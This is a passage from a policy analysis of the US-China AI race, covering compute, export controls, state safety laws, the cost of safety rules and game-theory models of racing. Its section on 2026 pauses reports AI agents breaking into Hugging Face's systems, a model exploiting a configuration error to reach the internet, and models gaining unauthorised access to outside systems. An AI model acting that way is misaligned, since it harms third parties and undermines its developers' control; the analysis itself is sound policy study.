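The American advantage in computing power is much greater. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Investment plans suggest that this gap will persist. In testimony to the House Select Committee, published by the Brookings Institution as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) says that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies were planning to spend $650 billion in 2026.

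Export controls are part of the reason. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Chinese factories can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so they print each layer in several passes on older machines. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. A related Huawei chip, the 950DT, can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. If the 950PR is about as fast as the 950DT, Huawei's output for the year would have the combined peak speed of some 30,000 Rubins. Huawei partly compensates by wiring many chips into one system, which uses more electricity.

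Both governments changed their chip policies during 2026. Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a fairly advanced chip, but Beijing made Chinese companies get approval before buying any. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had sold none. Later in the year the Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai delayed new models as a result. Any chip controls that Congress adds to the year-end defence bill would add to these measures.

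Chan thinks the controls have slowed China in the near term but may speed up its chip industry later. Chinese suppliers had nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held 90% or more before 2023. The controls would have raised the Chinese share by shutting Nvidia out even if Chinese factories had made no more chips, so the increase is weaker evidence of Chinese success than it looks. Any estimate of China's total computing power is uncertain, since it depends on how many chips smugglers bring in and how much capacity Chinese firms rent abroad.

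Optimists about China's AI prospects often point to its electricity supply instead. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American data centres are struggling to get connected to the grid. Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap electricity helps China run inefficient chips but can't replace the advanced ones it lacks.

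Even if the United States has ten times the computing power, its models aren't years ahead, partly because matching a result takes less computation than achieving it first. Methods improve quickly. Abiri reports that the price of running a model of a given standard fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Chinese developers have also had to work hard at efficiency. Many of their models activate only a small part of the network for each word, and some store their parameters as less precise numbers, which saves memory. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. But extra computing power also lets a country run more experiments and serve more users, which tests of a single model don't measure.

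### Use in the economy

Figures on diffusion tend to favour China, but most of them measure popularity. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed 700 million downloads, according to Graylin, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users. In April 2026, four of the six models developers used most through the service OpenRouter were Chinese. Chan adds that Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for its customer service agent and that many Silicon Valley start-ups build on Chinese models. Developers like Chinese models because they are cheap, and because developers can run the open-weight ones on their own machines.

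None of this shows how much Chinese factories, hospitals or ministries use AI. A developer may download a model and never use it, and when Airbnb uses Qwen, the productivity gain goes to an American company. American AI companies also still earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do. Bloomberg Intelligence says China's AI industry might remain unprofitable until 2030 because more than 1,100 language models are competing on price. Low prices may still help AI spread, because they encourage customers to try it.

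China looks strongest in physical industry. It installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots, and the Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But industrial robots don't necessarily use advanced AI. Chan regards the American companies Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving. He expects American robotics firms to have more trouble with mass production than with software.

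### What China wants

Many critics of the race framing argue that China has a different goal. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. Their "AI Plus" programme promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government. Robotics is a priority in the latest five-year plan and for a $138 billion state investment fund. Kulacki (2025) similarly writes in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that AGI interests some people in China but does not drive Communist Party policy. Kulacki, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, relies mainly on one unnamed Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo, so he adds little independent evidence.

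Some Chinese companies want AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. DeepSeek also talks about reaching it. Chinese leaders, too, speak of AI in terms of strategic rivalry. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. But a government can want to lead in chips and robots without believing that a superintelligent system will decide the contest.

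On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. If the agencies are right, Chinese companies badly want to match American models. Any company selling a chatbot would want that, so the accusation doesn't show whether Beijing is making the all-out push for AGI that Representative Krishnamoorthi described to the House Select Committee.

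Beijing's requirement that laboratories ask permission to buy H200 chips is more revealing. A government that thought the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world would probably let its laboratories buy every good chip they could get. Beijing apparently gave up some speed to build a chip industry that Washington can't cut off. That industry would also be useful in a longer race to AGI, so the decision is evidence that Beijing isn't sprinting to AGI, but not that it doesn't want AGI. Abiri notes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and successive drafts of rules, because its internal deliberations are opaque.

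The evidence therefore favours Chan's account of Chinese policy, but it is less certain how long that account will remain true, because a country whose best laboratories are only months behind could change its aims quickly. Chan's account somewhat eases the worry that a frontier gate would let China reach AGI first, since China may not be trying very hard to do so. But it makes slow adoption more worrying. If China mainly wants to put AI to use, an American rule that delays AI in factories and hospitals would hold the United States back in the area where China is competing.

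### China's own safety rules

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States in some respects. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require algorithm filings and security assessments, and providers must keep their services in line with "core socialist values". The government dropped two provisions from an earlier draft, which would have required every provider to get a licence in advance and all generated content to be true and accurate. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, thinks Beijing traded oversight for speed as Washington did, but more narrowly, because it relaxed some procedural requirements while keeping its control over content.

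These requirements do little about loss of control. Companies use filings to tell the government what they are offering, and content rules govern what a chatbot may say about politics. According to Abiri, the Measures don't require anyone to show that a model would stay under human control. They also cover services for the public, so a laboratory could use a powerful system internally without falling under them. A frontier gate like Aguirre's would apply earlier, at training.

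Chinese leaders talk about wider dangers. Xi has warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges", and Kulacki's expert said the government was very concerned about AI's social, cultural and political effects. But publicly released Chinese models still have weak protections against misuse. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks when the institutes asked it to. Chan says Chinese models are worse than American ones at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can strip out the safeguards that remain.

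Both sides of the American debate can find support in this record. Graylin points out that China's AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world, so the US could regulate AI without conceding the race. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Chinese companies are unrestricted, but it doesn't show that China would match an American assurance requirement or frontier gate, because most of the Chinese rules he has in mind serve a different purpose.

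### Does a lead last?

Abiri argues that the case for trading safety for speed depends on a short burst of speed producing a lasting lead, and that AI knowledge spreads too quickly for that. Developers publish papers and open models, researchers change employers, and intruders steal companies' secrets. In 2023, 65.7% of new foundation models, the large general models that other products build on, were open source. DeepSeek reportedly matched OpenAI's o1 with training that cost about $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, although its full development costs were probably much higher.

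The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) add in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that a competitor can learn a lot from seeing that something works. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, the first of its models to reason at length before answering, but its release in September 2024 showed everyone that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Competitors also copy more directly. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distill its models. Arbel and Tokson conclude that there is no finish line and that a temporary lead brings little reward.

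Their examples show that a particular advance doesn't stay exclusive for long, but not that the United States loses its lead. By the time China has copied one advance, American companies have usually made another. CAISI's trend lines show the gap persisting at roughly eight months. Such a lead depends on continued progress, which is what people who make the China argument worry about losing.

If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, a US slowdown would slow them too, and China would take longer to catch up than the gap in months implies. Nobody knows how large this effect is. Chan thinks that distillation is a serious problem but that it can't fully explain Chinese progress, since Chinese laboratories publish real innovations that American researchers recognise.

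Some advantages are harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the makers of extreme ultraviolet machines and stealth aircraft have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage lies in factories and in skills that nobody has fully written down. The American lead in chips rests partly on the same things. Secrecy may also help. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and companies now hide much of their models' reasoning, which competitors could otherwise use to train their own models. Even the movement of researchers may favour the United States. Qian reports that 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025.

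The most important reply concerns automated AI research. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that once AI systems can do most AI research, human researchers will no longer limit the pace. Progress would then compound, and whoever got there first could turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. Arbel and Tokson answer that technologies normally show diminishing returns, that the supply of chips and electricity would limit progress, and that competitors would catch up once their own systems began improving themselves.

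Simple arithmetic shows what they disagree about. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every d months and China follows the same path six months behind. The American level is then always 2^(6/d) times the Chinese one. If capability doubles every 12 months, the ratio is about 1.4. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 64. Under steady exponential growth, both the lag in months and the ratio stay constant, but a faster pace makes the same six-month lag a much larger gap in capability. If China also had too little computing power to keep up that pace, the lag itself would grow.

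Even a ratio of 64 would be temporary if both countries eventually ran into the same limits. To make its advantage permanent, the leader would have to do something irreversible while it was ahead, such as disabling its rival's AI programme. Arbel and Tokson say anyone who means this by winning should say so openly, because it would amount to an attack on a country at peace. Others who expect a decisive advantage hope instead to stay ahead and negotiate limits from a position of strength.

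It is reasonable to take this possibility seriously. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* criticises the rhetoric of an AI race, calls it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. The evidence from 2024 to 2026 supports the view that advances spread within months, but people still directed most of the research in that period, so the evidence can't show what would happen once they no longer did.

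Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, and he wants that lead to be as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be to feel comfortable slowing down, and none of them had a clear answer.

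## How much of the US lead would safety requirements use up?

If the US lead in models is only four to eight months, it matters whether a safety rule delays developers by days or years, and that depends mainly on the kind of rule. The state laws that now apply to American frontier developers probably delay them by a few days. A halt in training delays them by about as long as it lasts. Certifying AI for aircraft or hospitals hardly slows frontier development, but it delays use in those settings.

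### What the state laws require

California passed a law for frontier AI developers in September 2025. New York passed one later that year and finalized it in March 2026, and Illinois followed in summer 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison, finds that the three laws share a template. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

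California's AI law, SB 53, imposes no waiting period before a model's release (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, but it can do so on the day of release. It must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law leaves most of the substance to the developer, which chooses its own risk thresholds and may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Every three months, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

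New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It shortens the time for reporting incidents to 72 hours and lets a new state office write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois adds an annual audit from 2028. An independent auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Fines in both states reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue.

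These laws are much less demanding than an assurance requirement would be. An auditor in Illinois will check whether a company followed the law and its own framework, but no developer has to prove that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Large developers were also doing much of this work already. California accepts a developer's system card, which describes the tests of a new model, in place of a separate report. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked California to treat it as compliant because it had signed a voluntary European code. It also quotes a draft of President Trump's executive order that describes SB 53 as a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law".

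### Alexander's estimate

Few people have tried to calculate the burden of safety requirements. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power, which he considers worth one to two years. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test frontier models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. A company would pay higher salaries for the same work, so he allows $25 million. He expects GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, and testing would cost about a thousandth of the lower figure.

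People at AI companies told Alexander that safety requirements would raise training costs mostly through complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested an increase of 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for the outside audits and location-reporting chips he expects safety advocates to ask for next. If training costs 2% more, the same budget buys about 2% less of it, and a tenfold advantage shrinks to about 9.8-fold.

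Alexander makes fairly clear that the inputs are rough. The nonprofits' budgets are his guesses, and he cites unnamed employees for the increase from 0.1% to 1%. He says in a note that his account of the race, including how many years a tenfold advantage is worth, comes mostly from personal conversations.

Alexander's figure for the cost of training may be his weakest. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Assuming each GPU cost $3 an hour, using 100,000 for 100 days would cost $720 million. Spending $25 million on testing would then add 3.5%, before any allowance for delay. But one training run is only part of what a company spends on developing a model, so testing would add a smaller percentage to the total. The true percentage could easily be several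 times Alexander's, so it makes sense to consider 10% and 20% as well.

### From cost to time

Alexander gives only the 9.8-fold ratio, but a simple model can convert it into days. The figures that follow are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the whole lead comes from computing power and grows with the logarithm of the ratio of US to Chinese computing power, so that each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. If a rule multiplies the cost of training by c, a tenfold ratio falls to 10/c, and the rule uses up ln(c)/ln(10) of the lead.

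A 2% rise in cost would use up ln(1.02)/ln(10), or about 0.9%, of the lead. That is three days of a one-year lead or six days of a two-year lead.

| Rise in training cost | Compute ratio left | Share of lead used | Of a 4-month lead | Of a 1-year lead | Of a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 0.9% | 1 day | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 | 4% | 5 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| 20% | 8.3 | 8% | 10 days | 29 days | 58 days |
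| 100% | 5.0 | 30% | 37 days | 110 days | 220 days |

Even if Alexander is wrong by a factor of ten, the rules use up less than a tenth of the lead. Cost alone would use up half the lead only if training became more than three times as expensive. On Alexander's figures, the chip sales to China that he opposes would cut the ratio to about two, which by the same formula uses up 70% of the lead.

The formula doesn't apply to a pause, because a pause uses up the lead directly. If all American work stopped for two weeks, the US would lose about a ninth of a four-month lead, however many chips it owned. A one-year delay is three times as long as that lead, and one and a half times as long as an eight-month lead. These figures assume that China keeps its pace, although its developers would have fewer new American models to copy.

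The effect on the lead also depends on whether a rule's delays add up. If developers had to test every model for 30 days before release but could train the next one in the meantime, every release would come 30 days later, but the delay wouldn't grow. A rule that permanently slowed research would reduce the lead further each year. If American progress became 2% slower and China's didn't change, the lead would shrink by about a week a year. With a 10% slowdown, a four-month lead would last a little over three years.

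### Krishnan's objections

Rohit Krishnan answers Alexander in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agrees with most of Alexander's individual points but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow, mainly because a company can't separate safety work from everything else it does. More evaluators and procedures mean more coordination, and researchers get through fewer ideas. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees work in the legal department, but he thinks the strain on the business is far greater than their 2.5% share of the staff.

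Krishnan is right that delay matters more than the price of testing. The harm from slower research grows every year, while Alexander's ratio treats the burden as a single rise in price. But Krishnan doesn't measure the strain at Facebook, and he acknowledges that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify it. Alexander also meant his 1% to include delay and complexity. A published framework and a quarterly summary seem unlikely to get in most researchers' way, although an audit might if it led managers to add approvals throughout the company.

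Krishnan also wonders whether the brilliant 22-year-olds AI companies want to hire would put up with more compliance work. One reader replied that the strong researchers they knew wanted to build AGI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic. Both are only giving their impressions.

Krishnan's warning about a regulatory ratchet has better support. He points to finance after 2008, aviation after the September 11 attacks and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as cases where reasonable rules created an apparatus that kept expanding. Frontier AI laws have already expanded in one respect. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a kill switch, and the later SB 53 left out the audits. Nine months after California enacted SB 53, Illinois lawmakers adopted an audit requirement. Alexander had predicted that audits would be the next demand.

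Lawmakers have also weakened rules. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that narrowed SB 53, including one that limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. New York revised its act to bring it closer to California's. When Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained, according to Broadband Breakfast, that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Rules could still keep getting stricter, but so far lawmakers have both tightened and loosened them. Alexander, like Beall and Clark, thinks a small rule now may prevent a much larger one after an accident.

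Several of Krishnan's examples concern other kinds of law, such as rules on deepfakes or rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. He finds many such proposals too vague to judge. That is a good reason to look at each rule separately, but it isn't much evidence about the cost of SB 53. Alexander himself opposes the original Colorado act.

The two also disagree about whether safety rules could help the United States. Alexander notes that SB 53 makes developers describe how they protect unreleased models, and that good security keeps out Chinese spies. Krishnan replies that companies already guard models worth billions, and that better security helps only if China's progress depends on theft. His second point holds for distillation, because a competitor can distil a model through ordinary accounts without stealing its weights.

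Krishnan's remaining objections concern how much a lost week would matter. He thinks China could quickly become interested in AGI, in which case its present focus on applications offers little reassurance. He also takes five uncertain factors, including the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment (making AI act as its developers intend), and gives each four possible settings, which makes 1,024 combinations. He asked Anthropic's model Claude to assign the probabilities and doesn't claim they are accurate, so the exercise isn't evidence about which future is likely. But it shows why people can agree on how much delay a rule would cause and still disagree about the rule. A few weeks could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself during a close race, but Krishnan thinks even a six-month delay might be fine if a durable American advantage in computing power means the race isn't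 close.

### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence about delay comes from developers that stopped some of their own work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then paused some reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for success. OpenAI was also worried about Astra, a model it had not yet released that looked capable of dangerous cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its cyber abilities.

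OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

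Anthropic had begun earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, faster than it could check them. It stopped changing them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused work on most new features. The company also paused some training after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

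| Pause | What stopped | How long | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments used in reinforcement learning | About a month | Staff tested and repaired existing environments |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
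| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Agents tested the company's defences |

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Yet it released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run. In mid-August, while that run was still on hold, its researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting, according to Fortune (2026). That count doesn't show how large or useful the experiments were, and it could have risen just because researchers were handing more of their work to AI agents.

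If OpenAI's two pauses with known dates had stopped all progress, they would have used up 25 days, or about a fifth of a four-month lead. Much of the work continued, so the loss was probably smaller, although the largest run was delayed by more than two weeks. Estimates of the gap with China in hacking ability were much the same in October as in July, so the pauses had no obvious effect on it.

That comparison can't settle the question. The two estimates come from different organisations and cover different Chinese models. The large run that OpenAI delayed longest was for future versions of Astra, so any lost ground would show up in those versions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused some of Astra's own training for two weeks, but not how much this delayed the model's release. Nobody knows what either company would have achieved without the pauses.

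The pauses are also weak evidence of what a compulsory slowdown would do. The American lead depends on whichever company is ahead, so when one pauses, another can keep the country in front. A law that stopped every American developer at once would remove that protection. OpenAI and Anthropic could also choose which work to stop and when to resume, and their pauses lasted only weeks. Unlike a two-week halt, a one-year halt might drive researchers and investors elsewhere.

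Some of the delay happened because OpenAI had taken too little care earlier. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards it already used in its public products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A requirement to use them in research as well might therefore have saved time. The stronger safeguards require additional computing power for as long as they are used. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. If all training needed 20% more computing power as a result, that would use up about 8% of the lead under the formula above. The real share should be lower because the company doesn't monitor everything, but it is still far more than Alexander's 2%. OpenAI adopted this monitoring even though the law didn't require it.

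### Approval before use

Neither Alexander nor Krishnan estimates how much of the US lead an assurance requirement would use up. Developers could keep training frontier models while a hospital or an airline waited for approval, so any loss would be in the adoption of AI.

Medical device regulation gives some idea of how long approval could take. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, makers of most moderate-risk devices must notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling them. The agency has 180 days to decide on an application for the riskiest class. Actual approval can take much longer than these deadlines, because the company has to gather its evidence first and the FDA doesn't count the time it spends waiting for answers. The act also lets a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan of future changes. The manufacturer can then retrain its software within that plan without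 applying again, which removes much of the delay that the FAA accepts for updates in aviation.

Aviation is slower. Even if it meets its latest target, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee will have spent seven years on its machine learning guidelines. Nobody can say how long it would take to approve a neural network for the most critical functions, because there is no method for doing so yet. Dropping the approval requirement would put such networks into cockpits sooner, but engineers would know no more about whether they were safe.

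The largest claim about lost adoption comes from the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, who estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That includes $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it can't show what certification of aircraft or medical AI would cost.

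Colorado's original AI Act might have provided better evidence. It required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI to make decisions about people to assess its effects every year, notify everyone affected and hear appeals. Alexander expected small organisations to avoid AI rather than risk breaking the law, which is plausible because a small clinic has no compliance department. He considered this a much greater threat to American competitiveness than SB 53. But Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so his prediction was never tested.

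Safety checks can also slow the use of AI when no regulator requires them. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running tasks. Some customers will find this a nuisance, but others may not want to run a powerful agent without such checks. An assurance requirement could likewise slow adoption or speed it up, since the White House counts distrust and a lack of clear standards among the causes of slow adoption.

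An assurance requirement would delay American use of AI more overall if it covered more uses or if approval took longer. For example, if high-consequence uses accounted for 5% of the economic value of AI and approval delayed each of them by a year, the average delay across all uses, weighted by value, would be 0.05 × 12 months, or about 18 days. If lawmakers defined high-consequence uses broadly enough to include 20% of the value, and approval took two years, the average delay would be almost five months.

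## When does a rival make it rational to take more risk?

A safety rule that delays AI development by only a few days might still be a mistake if those days decided which country dominates the world. A country in that position could sensibly accept dangers that it would refuse without a rival. Whether it should depends partly on how the rival responds, so researchers have used game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models help work out which beliefs about the risks of AI would justify a race, though they don't measure those risks.

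### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to build AGI and holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma if each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both held back than if both raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this game in *Against racing to AGI* to represent what people who favour a race believe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, finds the same structure in the familiar claim that if we don't build it, somebody worse will.

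In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts his partner will settle for a hare. If a race between two countries works this way, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this game a trust dilemma and argue that it describes a race to superintelligence. The table shows the payoffs each paper uses.

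| What the countries do | US payoff, prisoner's dilemma | US payoff, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| US races, China holds back | 4 | 2 |
| US holds back, China races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

Payoffs can be compared only within a column. If China holds back, the United States gains by racing in the prisoner's dilemma (4 against 3) but loses heavily by racing in the stag hunt (2 against 10). If China races, the United States does better by racing too in both games, so a stag hunt can still end in a race that neither country wants.

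In a stag hunt, how confident the United States must be that China will hold back depends on the payoffs. Let p be the chance that China holds back. With the payoffs Katzke and Futerman chose, holding back is worth 10p to the United States and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p exceeds 1/9. They conclude from this kind of comparison that governments wouldn't need perfect means of checking on each other. But if racing against a restrained China were worth 9 instead of 2, holding back would be better only if p exceeded one half.

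### What decides which game it is

The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives a condition that separates the two games. In its model, two identical countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other can only adopt the technology afterwards and receives B. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss k, which stands for disasters such as an uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war.

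If China keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating raises the United States' expected value by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but adds danger with an expected loss of k. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than k and a stag hunt if it is smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that being first is worth 100 (A), being second is worth 20 (B), and accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The gain is then 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if k is 10 and a stag hunt if k is 20. If accelerating raised the chance only to 55%, the gain would be 4, and any k above 4 would make restraint the better choice as long as China also held back.

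Abraham and colleagues don't estimate any of these quantities, so despite its title, their study doesn't establish that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. They also assume that the two countries are identical and agree about the risks, and they combine the rewards for inventing AGI with the rewards for using it. Chan told the House Select Committee that China cares more about using AGI than inventing it. If so, China loses less by being second and has less reason to race.

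The model's most important assumption for US policy is that the shared cost, k, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once China has accelerated, the United States faces the full danger anyway and loses nothing by joining in, so a race between the two is stable in the model however dangerous AGI is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger. If American acceleration added a further cost m, joining a race China had already begun would make sense only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeded m. A government that thinks its own hurried system might escape control therefore has a reason to be careful even if its rival is not.

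In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Each can hold back for as long as the other does, and start racing permanently if the other cheats. This conditional restraint can last if AGI seems far off and both countries earn more while holding back than while racing. It becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating. It also requires each country to notice when the other has cheated. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous capabilities, and finds that these too could create conditions for cooperation.

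### How much care a competitor will take

Countries in the RAND model can only be fast or careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an older model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus s, wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

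The risk of disaster rises with enmity and usually with the number of teams. It falls as μ rises, because capability then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. The table gives some probabilities calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
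|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader can see how close its nearest rival is. It cuts its precautions until the rival would no longer gain by cutting further to overtake it. The leader's safety level then equals its lead in capability divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader that is only 0.2 ahead has a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of causing a disaster. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can't tell whether the contest is this close, so it has less reason to cut corners.

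The model gives some support to people who want a large American lead, because a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions. It is less reassuring about a lead of a few months that several institutes measure and publish. But in the model a team that wins by even the smallest margin takes the whole prize, so small differences in capability matter far more than they might in reality. The result also concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it gives no reason to think that the United States would be worse off knowing how carefully Chinese developers test their systems.

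### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a government might weigh the dangers. Let q be the chance that the United States leads, r the risk of catastrophe if it does, and c the risk of catastrophe if China leads. A safe American lead is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a world led safely by China is worth v. The expected value of a policy is then

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)(1 − c)v.

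Suppose c, the risk of catastrophe if China leads, is 0.2. Speed gives the United States an 80% chance of leading and a 20% risk of catastrophe if it does, so its value is 0.64 + 0.16v. Caution lowers those figures to 70% and 10%, so its value is 0.63 + 0.24v. Caution is better if v is more than 0.125, that is, if a safe world led by China is more than an eighth as good as one led by the United States. If caution lowered the chance of leading only to 78%, its value would be 0.702 + 0.176v, and it would be better for any v of zero or more.

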